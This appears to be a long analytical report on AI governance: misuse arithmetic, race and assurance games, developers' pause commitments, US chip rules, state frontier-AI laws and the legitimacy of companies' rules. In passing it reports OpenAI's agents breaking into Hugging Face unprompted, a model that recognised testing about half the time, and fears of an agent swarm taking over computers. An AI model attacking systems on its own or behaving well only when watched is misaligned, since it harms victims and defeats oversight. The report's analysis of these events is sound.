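| Lag of 2 months | 15 |
| Lag of 7 months | 52.5 |

The objection is right when *s* is close to 1, as it probably is for scam emails. For an attack that only the strongest models can carry out, *s* may be close to 0 during the lag, and refusals then prevent nearly all the misuse they catch. Evidence about real attackers suggests that *n* is the most neglected of the three numbers. If an attacker can get help from Claude by claiming to be a security tester, Claude refuses few harmful uses, and a longer lag prevents little additional misuse.

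Restricting one ability produces the gain of 30 only once, because outsiders can supply that ability after four months. If participants keep developing new dangerous abilities and outsiders stay four months behind on each, the gain recurs with each new ability. If outsiders stop following, as China's proposed export ban might encourage, *L* grows.

### What defenders can fix in time

The formula assumes that the 30 refused users give up. A patient attacker might instead wait four months and use a model from a developer outside the regime. If all 30 wait and succeed, the refusals only delay the harm. But suppose defenders have by then used the strongest models to fix 60% of the flaws that these attackers needed. Then 18 of the 30 later attempts fail. If half of the users give up and half wait, the refusals and repairs together prevent 15 + 9 = 24 uses.

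UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving them Mythos first, relies on the same reasoning. But a fix protects people only after they install it, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw was. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. SiliconANGLE reported that attackers picked up newly published exploit code in under 48 hours in 88% of the cases CrowdStrike counted between January and June 2026.

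Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend its systems when OpenAI's agents broke in in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI thought this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. A browser maker might repair most of its flaws within a four-month lag, while a hospital with old equipment might repair hardly any, so the same refusals would protect the browser's users much more than the hospital's patients.

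## Whether restraint by some developers gives outsiders the lead

A developer that slows its own research could lose its lead to less careful companies. Anthropic gave this reason for rewriting its safety framework. It wrote in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one company paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". This worry differs from the worry that an attacker will take a harmful task to another supplier's model, because it concerns who builds the most capable systems and would remain even if nobody misused a model.

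### The argument and its weak points

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Restraint costs a developer its position.
2. Outsiders keep pace, so they can take the lead.
3. Outsiders are less safe than participants.
4. Restraint by participants therefore raises the overall risk.

Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explained in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) that each week a company waits, its rivals can release a better model and win customers, investors and researchers. Pausing could put a company further behind as AI takes over more of the research. If OpenAI paused for a month today, its competitors would gain about a month, but a competitor whose AI did all of its research might make several months' progress in that time.

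Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks caution can also strengthen a company's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he wrote that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, and that he asks them to tell the employers they turned down why. Those employers then usually take more interest in the practice. Investors did not seem to mind caution. On 19 November, two months after Amodei publicly called for a slowdown, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest stock market debut on record. But it announced its most expensive act of restraint, a training delay, only after the sale.

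Outsiders trail the leading developers by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability. A six-week delay would use up between a fifth and a third of that lead, so a single short pause would not put outsiders ahead. A leader that withholds a model also gives them less to copy through distillation. OpenAI is probably the developer best placed to overtake Anthropic, and it has joined most of the same regimes.

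Some outsiders are less safe than participants, but DeepSeek's F on the Future of Life Institute's safety index was no worse than the grades of two participants, xAI and Mistral. The worst known incidents of 2026 also involved participants' models. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, which disclosed its case only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Participants may look harder for such incidents, but their record does not show that a lead is safe just because a participant holds it.

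Even if all three premises are true, whether the conclusion follows depends on how much each developer's risk changes. Suppose a careful leader has a 4% chance of causing a disaster if it hurries and 2% if it slows down, while a careless rival has a 3% chance as long as it trails. The total risk is about 7% if the leader hurries. If slowing down lets the rival take the lead and raises its risk to 6%, the total rises to about 8%. If the rival only gets closer and its risk rises to 4%, the total falls to about 6%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has reliable ones.

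### Two games with different answers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to restrain themselves or race. The tables list each developer's score for every outcome, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's score first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer's best outcome is to race while the other holds back.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
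| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraining. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 2 instead of the 3 it would get if both restrained.

In an *assurance game*, each developer likes mutual restraint best, perhaps because it thinks a race could end in a disaster that would ruin the winner too.

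| Assurance game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A should do whatever it expects B to do. If A thinks B will show restraint with probability *q*, restraint is worth 4*q* + 1(1 − *q*) to A on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. Two developers that both prefer mutual restraint will still race if each thinks the other's probability of restraint is below one half.

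Automated research would make this doubt more damaging, because a developer that restrained itself alone would fall further behind. If restraining itself alone were worth −3 to developer A instead of 1, A would need to be more than five-sixths sure that developer B would also restrain itself.

### What verification adds

Verification reduces the trust that a developer needs in an assurance game. If inspectors would catch B racing within weeks, A could resume before it lost much ground. Raising A's score for restraint alone from 1 to 1.8 would reduce the confidence it needs in B's restraint from one half to one sixth.

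In a prisoner's dilemma, the developers need a penalty as well as inspection, because A would race even if it were certain that B was holding back. If the penalty is 2 points whenever inspectors detect racing, restraint becomes the better choice once they detect it more than half the time.

Inspectors can more easily check whether a company follows its procedures than whether its model is safe. Rodriguez reported that around half the time, OpenAI's Astra could tell it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

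### Promises that depend on competitors

As written, Anthropic's original policy was unconditional. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's statement that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company could not meet its own safety procedures in time.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix sets out what the company will do in three situations:

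| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay if necessary "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
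| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commits Anthropic to a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the situation the competitive objection concerns. They also start late, because they apply only to "highly capable" models. In February that meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's July revision replaced this definition with two alternative tests: whether its models could fully substitute for its research staff at competitive cost, or whether progress had roughly doubled in speed for reasons probably linked to automated research. The revision kept the argument about collective action.

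The February policy also acknowledges that Anthropic will often lack the information to know which situation applies. This is a serious weakness in an assurance game, because if every developer waits for strong evidence of the others' restraint before promising its own, none of them will produce that evidence.

Anthropic also had a reason for the change that was unrelated to competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that reaching a high threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. An honest report of danger may be more valuable than a promise to stop that encourages a company to ignore the danger.

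Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change at Anthropic, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause alone. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the post replied that the old text had read as an unconditional promise, which is very different from a conditional one. The critic's argument is stronger, because readers could know that Anthropic might amend its promise without knowing that the promise already depended on other companies.

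OpenAI added a competitor clause in 2025. According to Rodriguez, it allows the company to relax its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without them. OpenAI keeps its requirements until a rival releases such a system, while Anthropic promises to follow the industry-wide standard only once it has evidence about its rivals. OpenAI's clause therefore favours restraint more when nobody knows what rivals are doing. But OpenAI decides for itself whether to use the clause, and a single careless release by any developer could be enough to trigger it.

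### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that developers should improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers. He had thought earlier calls for a pause made little sense because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he thought an extra year or two with current models could greatly reduce the risk.

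His plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

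The first step provides the verification that the other two need. Amodei compared it to bank supervision, in which officials sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that he also wanted companies to start setting voluntary standards without waiting for legislation.

According to Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, more than 1,300 employees of US frontier developers had signed an open letter asking the government to help develop the tools to pace automated AI research. Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, thought the risks were uncertain but serious enough to prepare for, and favoured measures that would do little harm if the fears proved exaggerated.

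Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms. Elon Musk of xAI replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect people from misuse of the newest models but would not address Amodei's first concern, since a company could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

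### Whether pacing protects the leaders

If the leading companies design a slowdown, it may suit their own interests. Mistral had made a similar charge in July, after it failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index. Axios quoted its complaint about "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". Mistral sells open-weight models and has its own interest in the matter, but Amodei's essay gives the charge some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

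Whether pacing favours the leaders depends on the kind of limit. A limit on how fast every developer may improve keeps the leading companies ahead. A ceiling on capability restricts the leaders first and lets others catch up, so it is much harder to explain as the leaders protecting themselves. A rule that requires expensive evaluators could also favour large companies, unless it exempts developers far from the frontier.

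### Pauses without an agreement

In September, OpenAI unilaterally paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it said came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI said it often made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. It also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra that month after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

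Anthropic followed on 30 November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had delayed early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models. It would also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei described the six-week training delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger.

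These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the competitive objection, in which no company can slow down unless all do. They are weaker evidence that the companies are playing an assurance game. OpenAI had its own reasons to stop after its agents broke into another company, since a second break-in could have driven away customers and led to lawsuits. Anthropic's delay fits the assurance game better because no incident forced it, although the delay also gave the company an argument for the legislation it proposed the same day. All the pauses lasted weeks or a few months, so they do not show that either company would hold back for a year while a rival passed it.

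### Agreement or law

By late November the two companies had made competing proposals. Reuters reported in *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with 'perplexity' as key safety metric* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that developers commit to staying within common capability limits until they could better monitor their models. The limits would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, where lower is better.

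The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported OpenAI's perplexity figures on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open mathematical problems, and OpenAI expected further large changes between 0.68 and 0.70. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. He acknowledged that developers use different test data, and that step-by-step reasoning can make a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

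On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that shared standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They also said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. A company in a prisoner's dilemma might say the same, since it gains when its rivals hold back. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* noted that the proposal named no one to verify compliance and set no consequence for breaking the limits.

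Amodei called for legislation. His second essay proposed mandatory risk assessments, embedded evaluators, and testing by government agencies or licensed third parties with power to block a model. It also proposed safety thresholds for further progress and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model could help build its successor. OpenAI's plan could work if developers race mainly because they don't trust one another to hold back. If they would race even when sure of their rivals' restraint, they need penalties, which only Amodei's plan could supply.

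Some critics thought Amodei's plan was not cautious enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a post on the blog thezvi, doubted that the tests and audits would have any force. It also argued that existing evaluators had less than the employee-like access the companies had promised, partly because the companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. If so, evaluators lack some of the access they were meant to have to check the companies' other promises.

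### Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies would not settle the matter if they think Chinese developers will continue. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His remark describes a race in which winning is the best outcome, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, Bloomberg expected Trump to clash with the Democratic Congress elected in November, some of whose members wanted stricter rules.

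Amodei proposed seeking coordination with China while restricting its access to advanced chips, chip-making equipment and American models. In assurance-game terms, such restrictions reduce what the United States would lose by holding back if China races anyway, so it needs less trust in China to try it. They may also make China less willing to agree. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called his plan an attempt to preserve American dominance and exclude China from AI governance.

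The two governments agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Each side could use it to warn the other after an accident, but neither would learn from it how fast the other's developers were training their next models.

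## How rules can bind developers who did not agree to them

A developer that joins no voluntary regime still needs chips, servers, customers and somewhere to publish its models. Whoever controls access to one of these can attach conditions to it, so a developer may have to follow rules it never agreed to. Developers are hardest to reach this way when they publish their models for download and have no assets in the state that wants to enforce the rule.

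### Cloud providers, model hosts and app stores

Cloud providers attach terms to the use of their servers and can cut off customers who break them. In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and the next month the company disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Microsoft said it had not looked at the unit's data, so it had to rely on outside reporting and its own business records. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud.

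Cloud terms mostly govern what customers do with the servers. They generally do not require customers that train models to test them for dangerous abilities, so a developer could skip every safety test without breaking those terms.

Model hosts such as Hugging Face deal directly with developers that publish weights. A host can remove a file for users in every country at once, without a court order. But uploaders can disguise what a file does, as volunteers did when they copied Civitai's banned models to Hugging Face. Developers can also choose another host, such as Alibaba's ModelScope in China, so a ban on Hugging Face would not take a Chinese model off the internet.

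App stores control how most people install software on their phones. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, reported finding 55 nudify apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, although both companies' rules forbid sexual content of this kind. Google suspended some of the apps in its store. Apple said it had removed 28, and at that point about 19 of the apps on the group's Apple list were still available. Removing every app would still have left the nudify websites, which people can open in a phone's browser.

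None of these suppliers can reach a model that is already on someone's own computer, and an attacker with some technical skill needs only one copy.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

Chip makers supply something that developers cannot copy. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, effective 19 November 2026, to restrict this practice. The bureau said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

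The rule requires exporters to get a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's speed multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule therefore covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Paris, as Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule does.

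An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than a thousand times that much computing power at the end of 2025. Running constantly at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 760 H100s would take more than four years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A developer below the threshold could still adapt an existing model or serve one to many users.

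If an American company wants to sell servers to a data centre in Norway, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expects it to obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them, directly or indirectly (National Law Review, 2026). If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the seller has to resolve that warning sign before shipping. The seller must also tell the data centre that it will need permission if it later rents restricted amounts of computing power to such companies.

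The controls still apply after the chips are sold. If the Norwegian operator signs up a large Chinese customer a year later, it needs authorisation from BIS, even if the original purchase was lawful. It cannot avoid this requirement by building the American chips into a foreign-made machine. Data centres that already served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

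This is state law enforced through private gatekeepers. US officials have no general right to inspect a Norwegian data centre, but they can punish an American seller, and the seller can withhold chips from the data centre. Acquiring banks police merchants for the card networks in much the same way. Here, though, a government wrote the rule, so a seller that ignores it breaks export law as well as risking its business.

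The checks depend on what customers disclose, and a shell company can hide its owner. Operators may also try to stay under the threshold, which applies to a single data centre or several linked ones that share work. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advised companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted customers. BIS also exempts access used only for certain commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos, if the company files a notice. Outsiders may find it difficult to confirm that nobody uses those chips for anything else. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so the details could change.

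Chips inside China are a larger gap. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 allowed some sales to China on condition that the buyer screened its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. American officials would have difficulty checking this. China also makes its own chips, and a developer that trains on machines it owns has no cloud provider to check its identity.

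The November rule is also poorly suited to spreading safety standards, because it selects companies by nationality. Alibaba could not avoid the rule by publishing a safety framework, while the rule does not limit how many chips a careless French developer can rent. Limiting computing power may slow Chinese developers' efforts to match American models, but it gives them no reason to test their own.

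It also does not affect models that developers have already published. The same BIS rule removed an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had never enforced. Even that control had exempted openly published weights.

### Laws that make voluntary practice compulsory

Legislators can turn some companies' voluntary promises into duties for others. California did this with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature found that the major developers had already made publishing safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that some did not report consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

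New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. All three states define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and place their heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million. The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, whatever the developer's revenue.

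| Law | When it applies | Main duty for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, with the Code as one way to show compliance |
| California SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and file a disclosure statement |
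| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Publish a framework and hire an independent auditor every year |

A company that refuses to sign the EU Code does not have to follow the Code's measures, but it must still comply with the Act, which the AI Office can now enforce. The Act therefore binds Meta, which declined to sign, and Alibaba or DeepSeek if they offer a general-purpose model in the EU.

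California makes large developers follow rules they write themselves. Each must write a framework explaining how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and uses outside assessors. It must review the framework each year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. These summaries cover a form of use that does not appear in public data on requests and downloads.

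The duty to justify changes responds to a problem documented by Stelling and colleagues. They found that some companies had weakened their frameworks without a clear explanation, which made it hard for outsiders to tell a reasonable revision from a broken promise. They also found that most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions, including pausing development. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, so a precise promise now carries more legal risk than a vague one. The law could push careful developers toward looser wording, even as it makes developers without a published framework publish one.

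New York and Illinois go further by requiring developers to make a filing in order to operate. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years. The legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the governor negotiated changes, which became law in March 2026. The amended version is closer to California's law.

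Illinois added annual audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Under the engrossed bill, a late but not final version, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer has to publish a redacted copy of the report. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, but these rules on independence and publication have no counterpart in the White House Accord as its signatories have described it so far.

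Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three laws apply to any developer, wherever it is based, whose frontier models are available to people in those states. On that reading, Illinois could require audits from Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the Accord, and from large Chinese companies such as Alibaba, if they train models above the threshold. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill and published a governance framework designed to fit all three laws. A company that already follows such rules has a reason to want its competitors to follow them too.

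The thresholds leave out many of the developers that have joined no regime. In July 2026, Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The November chip rule could undermine the state laws by keeping Chinese developers below the threshold. Developers above it with less than $500 million in revenue have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about new models and reporting serious incidents.

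The federal government could also displace the state laws. In December 2025 the White House told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override them. The law firm Crowell & Moring doubted that such a standard would survive a legal challenge unless Congress had clearly given the commission that power.

On paper, these laws cover downloadable models. The California and Illinois laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy or modify, and the AI Act's preamble lists direct download among the ways of placing a model on the market. A Chinese developer could therefore take on legal duties in Illinois by publishing the weights of a large enough model on a site that people in Chicago use.

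Penalties can be hard to collect from a developer abroad. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek. If a Chinese developer has no money, staff or offices in the United States, Illinois would probably need help from a Chinese court, and courts generally do not collect another government's penalties. The EU would face the same difficulty.

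The EU partly addresses this problem by moving the duty to a company it can reach. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its model's distribution and another company then builds the model into a product for the EU market, the second company counts as the model's provider and takes on the duties. A software firm in Munich would have to consider those duties before using such a model, but someone running it privately would not.

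### Conditions on access in aviation and finance

Governments can also put pressure on other governments. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, sets safety standards for air travel and audits how well states supervise their airlines. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but its members can bar airlines from their airspace. In June 2025 the European Commission banned all airlines certified in Suriname and Tanzania because of weaknesses in those countries' safety oversight. For the airlines to regain access to Europe, the two governments have to improve how they regulate them, including on flights outside Europe.

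The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) depends even more on countries outside its membership. It has about forty members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow its standards against money laundering, most of them through regional bodies. Reviewers from other countries assess each one. The FATF may put those with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list", which leads foreign banks to treat their payments with more suspicion. In a 2021 study for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP.

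Nigeria is not a full member of the FATF, but it was on the grey list from February 2023 to October 2025, when it came off after strengthening its controls. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside the organisation adopt its standards because they think doing so is in their interest. They suggest two similar incentives for AI. States could get access to advanced AI or computing power only if they took part in a shared safety regime, or members could restrict imports of AI from countries that an international body had not certified.

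As a model for AI rules, the FATF has the practical advantage of working without a treaty. Each government writes the standards into its own law, and the others review the result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this as a way to harmonise national rules that make cloud providers check their customers. The weakness in the comparison, which the paper also identifies, is that money-laundering rules work through banks, while a developer can train a model on its own machines without any intermediary.

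The November chip rule applies similar pressure. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks buyers there may divert them. When BIS reviews an application, it considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well the country cooperates on enforcement. Malaysia therefore has a reason to police its own data centres more strictly, although it had no vote on the American rule.

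This is less stable than the FATF's arrangement. FATF members agree on a published standard and review one another, whereas the United States alone decides whether Malaysia has done enough, and it can change its mind. The US rule also favours American companies, whose chip purchases in the five countries can be exempt from the licence requirement if the seller files monthly reports. A government that tightens its controls may therefore mainly help American companies operate on its territory.

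An international body might be more widely acceptable but would be slow to build. Ho and colleagues expect standard-setting to lag behind the technology. They also warn that a small club of like-minded states could act quickly but might find it harder to bring in others later. China's absence would matter most, since it has leading developers and can supply itself with much of what a club could withhold. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) points to ICAO and its maritime counterpart as systems that combine standards, audits and accident investigations, but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

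Access conditions are harder to enforce on AI models than on aviation or banking, partly because a model's weights are a file that anyone can copy from one computer to another. An airliner needs a runway, where an inspector can meet it, and an international payment normally needs a bank at each end. Access conditions also have little effect on a government that is willing to go without access. North Korea has been on the FATF's list of the highest-risk countries for more than a decade without meeting its standards.

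The comparison with payments suggests that a state could act through a model's users when it cannot reach the developer. Anti-money-laundering rules can work when only one of the two banks in a transfer is in a country that enforces them. Similarly, a German hospital or a Brazilian bank that uses a model answers to its own regulator wherever the developer is. If regulators allowed such institutions to use only models that had passed an independent assessment, developers that wanted their business would have a reason to submit to one. The requirement would not reach a fraud gang running a downloaded copy, because the gang has no such regulator.

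## Whether companies' worldwide authority is legitimate

Unelected staff at OpenAI and Anthropic decide what people in Kenya or Brazil may do with a chatbot, whereas the California legislators who turn companies' safety promises into law answer to voters. Whether the companies ought to have that power is a question of *legitimacy*, the right to make rules that other people have good reason to accept. Social scientists usually study whether people accept a rule-maker, while philosophers ask whether they should.

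A company's authority can be effective or legal without being legitimate. Mastercard and Visa changed what Pornhub hosted by refusing to process its payments, whether or not they had any right to decide the matter. OpenAI breaks no law by forbidding a volunteer to write a campaign leaflet with ChatGPT, but the volunteer can still ask why a company should decide that.

### Kinds of legitimacy

In his work on forest certification, Cashore used three kinds of legitimacy taken from the sociologist Mark Suchman. *Pragmatic* legitimacy comes from self-interest, as when a bank accepts Anthropic's usage policy because it wants to use Claude. *Moral* legitimacy comes from approval, as when someone who opposes mass surveillance supports a ban on it. *Cognitive* legitimacy exists when people take a rule for granted. For example, hardly anyone asks why a chatbot refuses to explain how to make nerve gas.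 Suchman thought pragmatic legitimacy was the easiest to win and the easiest to lose. The bank, for example, may well leave when a rival offers better terms.

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between *input legitimacy*, which rules have when the people they affect take part in making them, and *output legitimacy*, which rules have when they solve those people's problems. Mastercard's ban on nudify services has a good claim to output legitimacy among the women whose photographs the services use, though none of them had a vote on it.

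### The case against company authority

People in most countries have no vote on a company's usage policy and may get little notice of changes. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their policies with effective dates, but they have no duty to consult anyone first or to answer objections. A user whom OpenAI bans can appeal to OpenAI. Outside review is rare in private governance, though Meta's Oversight Board has ruled on appeals about Facebook and Instagram posts since January 2021. The developers whose lawful games itch.io hid had no way to appeal to Mastercard.

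Some users also have less say than others over a developer's rules. An American who dislikes an American developer's rule can vote for a government that has power over the company, whereas Kenya's government can block the service, but that would leave Kenyans without it.

Companies could respond by being more open about their decisions, though they would still be the ones making them. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, Erman and Furendal accept that openness would strengthen accountability and transparency, both of which democracy needs, but argue that companies still lack the right kind of authority to make global AI governance democratic.

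### Consent, the right to decline and speed

Defenders of company authority reply that users agree to the terms, which is a better argument for large customers than for most individuals. Global Voices' *Big Tech, AI, and the quiet expansion of digital surveillance in Nigeria* (2026) points out that users may accept long terms without fully understanding them. Consent also means little without a reasonable alternative. David Hume made this objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He argued that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule merely because he could jump into the sea. Leaving ChatGPT is far easier than leaving a country, so Hume's objection has less force here, except for someone whose employer allows only one AI tool. Consent also cannot justify a rule to people who never signed up, such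 as a loan applicant whose bank uses Claude.

A second defence is that a company may decline to sell. A printer can turn down a pamphlet without governing anyone, because the author can go to another printer. This defence works well while other suppliers offer something similar, but then the refusal also prevents little harm. Anthropic's refusals mattered much more when it alone had Mythos and hundreds of organisations wanted access. As a company's refusals achieve more, they become less like ordinary choices about customers and need more justification.

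The last defence of companies' authority is that they can act quickly. A company can change a classifier within hours, whereas ISO's ballots alone take eight months. But governments can also act quickly. The US order of June 2026, for example, took effect the day Anthropic received it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called that order and the later limits on GPT-5.6 "improvised regulation", so quick public action has its own problems. Speed is a good reason for a company to act first in an emergency, but a poor reason to keep its rule in place for years without outside review.

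### What the public wants, and whether companies listen

Surveys suggest that people want public rules for AI but do not necessarily want companies excluded. The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and about three-quarters favoured international laws. Nearly as many supported regulation by government and industry together. KPMG has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells advice on AI governance.

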